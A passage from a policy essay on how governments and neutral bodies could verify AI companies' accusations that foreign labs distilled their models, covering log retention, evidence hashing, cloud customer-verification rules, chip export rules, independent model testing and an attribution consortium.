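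Even a licence from the president would not bind other countries. A company that broke into a server in Singapore on American authority would still be committing a crime in Singapore, where many American AI companies have offices and staff.

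## What a government would need to check these claims itself

A government has powers that no provider has. Police with a warrant can copy a reseller's log, which a provider's engineers could not take without committing a crime, and a prosecutor can make a bank identify a cardholder. But no government has publicly shown that it used these powers to test an accusation of distillation. When the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory in September 2026, they did not say which claims they had checked and which they had taken from the companies.

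### Getting the log before it disappears

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how police get customers' records from online services. Police can get an account holder's name, payment details, network addresses and session times with a subpoena. To get other records of the account's activity, they need a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", a phrase also found in the Entity List rules. To read the requests and answers, they generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody committed a crime. Congress wrote the Act for early email services, and courts have said little about how it applies to AI models.

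Distillation is not itself a crime, so an agent who wants a warrant to read the prompts sent from 400 suspicious accounts has to base the application on something else, such as the use of false names or stolen cards.

A provider can avoid the problem by volunteering its records, since the Act lets a company disclose them to protect its own rights or property. A provider that has accused someone of misuse has good reason to do so. This is the quickest route, but it lets the provider choose what the government sees.

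All of these routes depend on the provider still having the data. Police can ask a company to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and for another 90 after that, while they seek an order, but the company cannot preserve data it has already deleted. Ordinary API traffic is kept for only seven days. When Anthropic wrote to the senators about Alibaba on 10 June 2026, those seven days went back only to 3 June, so a request made that day would have covered only the last three days of a 45-day campaign. Where a customer has a zero-retention agreement, there is nothing to preserve.

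Anthropic's published policy allows it to keep requests for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, so the suspicious traffic probably survives, but the ordinary traffic, which an investigator also needs, does not. In the earlier example, 2,000 of Corvid's accounts used a rare prompt, but so did about 5,000 unrelated users, who had perhaps found it on a forum. If the provider kept records of only the 2,000 accounts it attributed to Corvid, an investigator who arrived six months later would see no sign that anyone else had used the prompt.

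A random sample would solve much of this problem. If the provider kept the requests of 100,000 of its 100 million users, the sample would contain about five of the 5,000, and the chance of its containing none would be below 1 per cent. Five users would be too few for an accurate count but enough to show that the prompt was circulating. But the provider would be storing the conversations of 100,000 people whom nobody suspects of anything. No American law requires a provider to keep such a sample, or to keep its logs for any minimum period.

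Courts can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order as an invasion of privacy, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The judge later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with the identifying details removed. This was a sensible compromise in a copyright case, where the text the model produced is what matters. Such records would be of little use for attribution, because investigators need the identifying details to work out who was responsible.

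### Showing that nobody changed the log

A court also needs to know that the log is what the provider collected at the time. Investigators establish this with a record of custody, which lists everyone who held the evidence and shows that it did not change. For digital files they use hashes, the same short codes that let providers compare prompts, because any change to a day's log also changes its hash. Since December 2017 the federal rules of evidence have let a qualified person certify a copy by its hash, usually without appearing in court to authenticate it.

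A hash can show only that a log has not changed since the hash was computed. If a provider hashes its log on the day it gives it to the FBI, the hash can show that the FBI's copy is faithful, but not that the log was unaltered in the months before. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published hashes with its accusations, so nobody could later use one to confirm that a log produced in court was the one the blog post was based on.

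The provider's conclusions need a different kind of proof than its logs do. American courts accept routine business records as evidence because companies rely on them and have little reason to falsify them. A spreadsheet that attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot is not a routine record, because someone prepared it to support an accusation. The engineer who grouped the accounts would probably have to testify as an expert and explain the method and its error rate. In a criminal trial, the defence could cross-examine the engineer and anyone who ran a forensic test on Moonshot's model.

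### Records from the companies in between

Once a request has passed through a transfer station, as Wei's did, the records that could identify the sender are spread among cloud platforms, resellers and payment firms. These companies differ greatly in which records they keep.

Banks keep the most identifying information. American banks have to verify each customer's identity when they open an account and keep the identifying details for five years after it closes. Anthropic linked accounts to DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods. If the shared method was a card, a grand jury subpoena to its issuer could reveal the cardholder's name, though the name would be nearly useless if an account merchant had recruited that person. Poison Claude's customers pay in cryptocurrency. Their payments may appear on a public ledger, but investigators can connect them to a name only if someone exchanges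 the coins through a firm that checks identities.

Cloud platforms and resellers within legal reach also answer legal demands, but they can only hand over what they collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, wrote in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not track who their customers are, in which case a subpoena would produce nothing that identifies them. Industry comments showed that cloud companies had no uniform practice for identifying customers either, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, both of which an account merchant can supply in bulk.

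### The unfinished rule on cloud customers

The US government has been trying to fix this since 19 January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. His order covered free and trial accounts and listed records that a company might keep, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet used for payment and the network address and time of each access. An investigator of Poison Claude would want nearly the same records.

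The department asked for comments that September and received 21. Some commenters warned that malicious users could get round identity checks, and others wanted exemptions for companies with good security practices. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order on AI that would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too. The department published a proposed rule covering both orders in January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. A summary by the law firm Akin, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), called the rule a substantial new compliance regime.

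The Commerce Department has not made its proposed rule on verifying cloud customers binding. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. A year later, Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still described cloud companies as having no binding obligation to verify their customers. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, the main basis for the duty on resellers. That duty was the part of the rule that would have mattered most for transfer stations. Trump left his own 2021 order in place.

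Even if finished, the rule would have covered only rented computing on which customers can run software of their own choosing, not customers who buy answers from Claude through Anthropic's API. It would have covered Amazon's customers, because the account they use to reach Claude through Bedrock can also rent servers. A transfer station could then have avoided the rule by moving from Bedrock accounts to direct Anthropic accounts.

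The usual objection to such a rule is privacy. Issues in Science and Technology argues that the government would learn who the customers are but not what they do on the service, and that no one calls it financial surveillance when banks do the same. But American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, and customers are not told about reports that name them. Identity checks on everyone who uses an AI model would also affect dissidents and whistleblowers, who have good reasons for anonymity, while professional fraudsters would pay strangers to pass the checks for them.

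### How ownership checks work in the chip rule

In November 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule on a related problem, Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. The rule shows what a government can require a seller to find out about a buyer, though it does not cover cloud customers in general.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to some foreign data centres. A supplier needs one if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance",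 a measure of a group of chips' combined computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Suppose Corvid, here a Chinese lab, sets up a company called Lark in Singapore, and Lark wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. Lark's registration is genuine and its directors live in Singapore, but the data centre still has to check who owns or controls it, directly or indirectly. The chip supplier is expected to obtain those checks and be able to produce them. If Lark splits the order between two sites that are networked to work as one, their capacity still counts together. If Corvid buys Lark a year after the chips arrive, the data centre needs a licence from then on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

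The rule's treatment of missing information is its most useful part for model access. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough of its customer checks, the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. In the distillation cases, a provider or government has had to prove who was behind an account, whereas here missing ownership information is reason enough for the seller to decline the sale. A provider could adopt a similar rule for its largest accounts without a new law.

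Some weaknesses carry over as well. Corvid might pay an independent businessman to set up Lark and own all the shares, so that the ownership records would show no link to Corvid. The rule covers indirect supply only where someone knows of it. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) lists other ways to defeat customer checks, including anonymous shell companies, virtual private networks that hide an address, and spreading one job over several groups of chips. Suppliers may have to learn about their customers' customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

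The rule would also miss most distillation. It can apply to a foreign data centre whose customer supplies AI models to a Chinese company, a description that seems to fit a transfer station, but only above the threshold. Chip speeds vary widely between models, but at a round 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 750 chips generate about 65 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the two larger campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would have taken two to six days, based on Interconnects' estimate of their size. A lab that spread 400 billion tokens over two months would use about a tenth of the capacity that triggers the rule. The rule doesn't cover Claude running in an American data centre, because nobody has exported the chips.

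The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill, but the bureau issued the rule before the bill became law. A data centre that loses a customer because of the rule could therefore argue in court that the bureau lacked the authority to issue it.

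Enforcement is another worry. Tan cites assessments by Congress's audit office that the bureau was already stretched by checking physical shipments. Much of the vetting would fall on the companies, which may be tolerable for a few hundred data centres, but providers have millions of accounts.

### A laboratory for testing models

No independent party has tested, under conditions both sides would accept, whether Kimi K3 learned from Fable. K3's weights are public, but Anthropic, the accuser, holds the answers and reasoning traces needed for the best test.

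A neutral laboratory could receive those materials from Anthropic under seal. Before opening them, it would publish the score that counts as a match. It would then test K3 alongside other models, some known to have learned from Claude and some known not to, all identified only by code numbers so that the testers wouldn't know which was which. A second laboratory would repeat the work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning them, handles samples in much this way. It sends each one to at least two approved laboratories, together with blank and deliberately contaminated samples, and the laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to stay approved.

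Getting enough innocent models to test would be the expensive part. If a test raises no false alarms on ten of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the laboratory would need to test about 300 innocent models with no false alarms. There aren't 300 independent developers of large models, so it would have to train many small ones itself and then argue that the result holds for a model as large as K3.

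| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST | AI Security Institute | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Early funding | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | £100 million in 2023 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Power to demand access | None, works by agreement | None, works by agreement | Yes, since August 2026 |
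| Main work | Testing models for national-security risks, including Chinese ones | Testing leading models for serious risks | Enforcing the AI Act's duties on model developers |

CAISI is the obvious candidate in the United States. It took its present name in June 2025. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the testing taskforce it leads, which includes the NSA and several government departments. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek's in September 2025 and then Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. The 2025 reports measured how capable the models were, how easily attackers could misuse them and how closely they followed official Chinese positions. The reports did not test whose answers the models had learned from, but a team that can run the other tests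 on a downloaded model already has much of the equipment it would need for this one.

CAISI's relationships with the accusers are harder to fix. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because these companies can withhold cooperation, CAISI has an incentive not to embarrass them. NIST (2026) also lists, among the agency's tasks under the government's AI plan, research on whether Chinese models match Communist Party talking points. This is reasonable to study, but Moonshot would say that CAISI had taken a side before the test began.

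The same plan recommends that NIST consider a formal guideline and voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes. A similar benchmark for detecting distillation would be a cheap way to start. It would contain models of known origin that any laboratory could practise on, and it would not require accusing anyone.

CAISI has also begun work with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating systems when the data or model cannot be shared. ExecutiveGov lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as reasons for such limits, and all three apply here. With such methods, a laboratory might run its test on Anthropic's computers and take away only the scores, without holding customers' conversations. It would still need the hashes to check that Anthropic had loaded the right answers.

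European law offers a way around part of the problem. Since August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open one, have had to publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template includes a section on synthetic data, where a developer should name the commercially available models that generated it. If Moonshot offers K3 in the EU and leaves Claude out of its summary, the Commission could ask whether the summary is accurate without having to establish who registered or owned the accounts in Singapore. It would still need forensic evidence or internal documents to show that the summary was inaccurate.

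### Intelligence, investigators and money

Secret intelligence can supply evidence that no log contains, but the public learns little from it unless the government releases some. In December 2014 the FBI attributed the hacking of Sony Pictures to North Korea with few details, and many security specialists doubted it. Three weeks later FBI director James Comey disclosed that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their network addresses, which only North Koreans used. In 2018, nearly four years after the attribution, prosecutors unsealed a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer. The complaint described email accounts, shared devices and connections between several attacks, so sceptics could then examine the reasoning.

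American rules allow officials to declassify information when the public interest outweighs the damage. Officials could release useful information without publishing an intercepted message. For the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, they could say whether the evidence came from a person, a communication or a provider, how confident they were, and whether a provider had seen the evidence before agreeing with the claim. A 1980 law allows something similar in criminal courts, where a judge can approve unclassified summaries in place of secret documents.

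Intelligence agencies may also prefer to keep watching a campaign rather than expose it. According to Tan, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, so it may be able to see the work Chinese developers do on those clouds. The same reasoning applies to Claude, because a campaign that runs through American servers can provide intelligence until somebody publishes an accusation about it.

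Of the three agencies behind the advisory, only the FBI conducts criminal investigations. CISA can issue subpoenas, but only to find the owners of vulnerable systems in critical infrastructure. The FBI has cyber investigators in every field office who know how to trace a server. A distillation case also needs someone who knows which version of a model was on sale in a given month. The impossible dates in the advisory's DeepSeek entry suggest that no such person read the final draft, or that their corrections were ignored.

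In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting $491 million from CISA's budget and $545 million from the FBI's, although Congress sets the final figures. CISA's staff fell by about a third that year, from about 3,400 to about 2,400. A smaller agency relies more on what companies send it.

### When the accuser supplies the evidence

A government could get a warrant, receive Anthropic's logs with a proper record of custody, and have a trained agent read them. The agent could then check Anthropic's reasoning, for example by trying other explanations for the same clues, but she could not check what the logs left out. Anthropic's filters determined which requests were flagged and kept, and its engineers decided which accounts to group. A mistake at either point would lead the agent to the same wrong answer Anthropic reached.

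SCSP labels its figures for the four labs that Anthropic had accused by June as provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts. Those figures add up to 45.35 million exchanges, but SCSP's headline total is 44.8 million. The reason is probably harmless, since Anthropic had rounded its total for the first three labs down to 16 million. But the difference of 550,000 exchanges is more than three times the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and outsiders have no logs from which to calculate the right figure.

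The FBI faced the same dependence after Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016. Its agents drew criticism for working from copies and findings supplied by CrowdStrike, which the committee had hired, instead of examining the servers directly. But the July 2018 indictment of 12 Russian military intelligence officers also described servers the hackers had rented in Arizona and Illinois and the bitcoin they had used to pay for infrastructure. CrowdStrike did not control the records of those rentals and payments, so they could have contradicted its account.

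In a distillation case, the government should be able to point to at least one piece of evidence that the accuser did not hold, did not choose and could not have prompted. Examples include an invoice from the company that hosted a proxy, or a match that a second provider found without a hint from the first. The agencies did not say they had such evidence in September.

### Audited logs, shared formats and an outside body

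The cheapest remedy is for each provider to compute a hash of its logs every day and deposit it with an outsider, such as an accounting firm or a court. If the provider later accused Corvid, an auditor could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had edited the log after the event. The Commerce Department already uses outside checks for some chip exports. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, an independent American laboratory must certify that certain chips shipped to China perform as described.

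Depositing a hash reveals nothing about customers, so it raises hardly any privacy problem. But if a provider erases a customer's conversation, as the law may require, the day's hash no longer matches the remaining log. The provider can solve this by hashing each record separately and then combining the hashes, which lets an auditor check the surviving records without seeing the erased ones. An auditor who opens the log will see customers' words, including those of Wei and others who shared the suspects' accounts. The provider could limit this by showing the auditor metadata first and text only for disputed accounts. A hash cannot show whether the provider recorded everything.

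A shared format for evidence would also help with vague claims such as "associated with". Security companies already exchange information about attacks in a standard format called STIX, which has fields for suspected actors and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A version for model misuse could require the exact identifier and dates of each model, the number of accounts, and separate confidence scores for the operator, the organisation and the state. Anthropic would have had to say how many of the hundreds of accounts it attributed to Moonshot matched a real person's profile. The required dates would have made it hard for the NSA, CISA and FBI to list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source for a model released eight months earlier.

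Standard records create a privacy risk because they are easy to share. If the format had a field for usernames, Dana, the engineer who might only have used the same transfer station as the culprit, could appear in the files of five companies and two governments within an hour, and a correction would have to reach all of them. The format should therefore leave names out by default and give each record an expiry date, so that a wrong suspicion does not stay on file permanently.

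Neither remedy gives anyone the job of deciding. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), from the American research institute RAND, proposed a body to do this, the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium, which nobody has set up. It would bring together technical experts from companies and universities with specialists in law and policy. Governments could not be members, so that no state could steer or veto a finding. The consortium would investigate major cyberattacks at the victim's request and with the victim's cooperation. It would publish its evidence and conclusions for others to criticise, but would not punish anyone.

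The design fits distillation badly in one respect. After a cyberattack, traces often remain on many victims' machines, and several firms can study the same malware. In a distillation case, the provider holds most of the evidence, and its claims are the ones in doubt. If the body acted only at a provider's request, it would hear only the cases that providers thought they could win. An accused lab should also be able to ask for an investigation, on condition that it opens its own training records. Moonshot, which responded with a joke about 15 days, could then offer its records as evidence. Observers could learn a little from a refusal, though a lab may have commercial reasons to keep its data private.

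Independence would also depend on funding. Microsoft, which sponsored RAND's study, sells OpenAI's models and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. A consortium funded by donations from AI companies would have the same problem as CAISI's voluntary agreements, but one without industry experts would struggle to interpret the logs. A levy on all large providers, paid whether or not they bring a case, would weaken the link between the consortium's funding and its findings.

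Privacy is the hardest objection to this remedy, because the body would need the text and the identities together. It would also have to include Chinese experts for Beijing to take its findings seriously, and some of the conversations in a transfer station's traffic could endanger their writers if a Chinese official read them. The consortium could let members from any country examine the method, the hashes and the statistics, but leave the raw conversations with a small team bound by secrecy and based where neither government can compel it to hand them over. Moonshot's lawyers would correctly object that their client could not see the evidence against it, although a court's confidentiality order would draw the same complaint.
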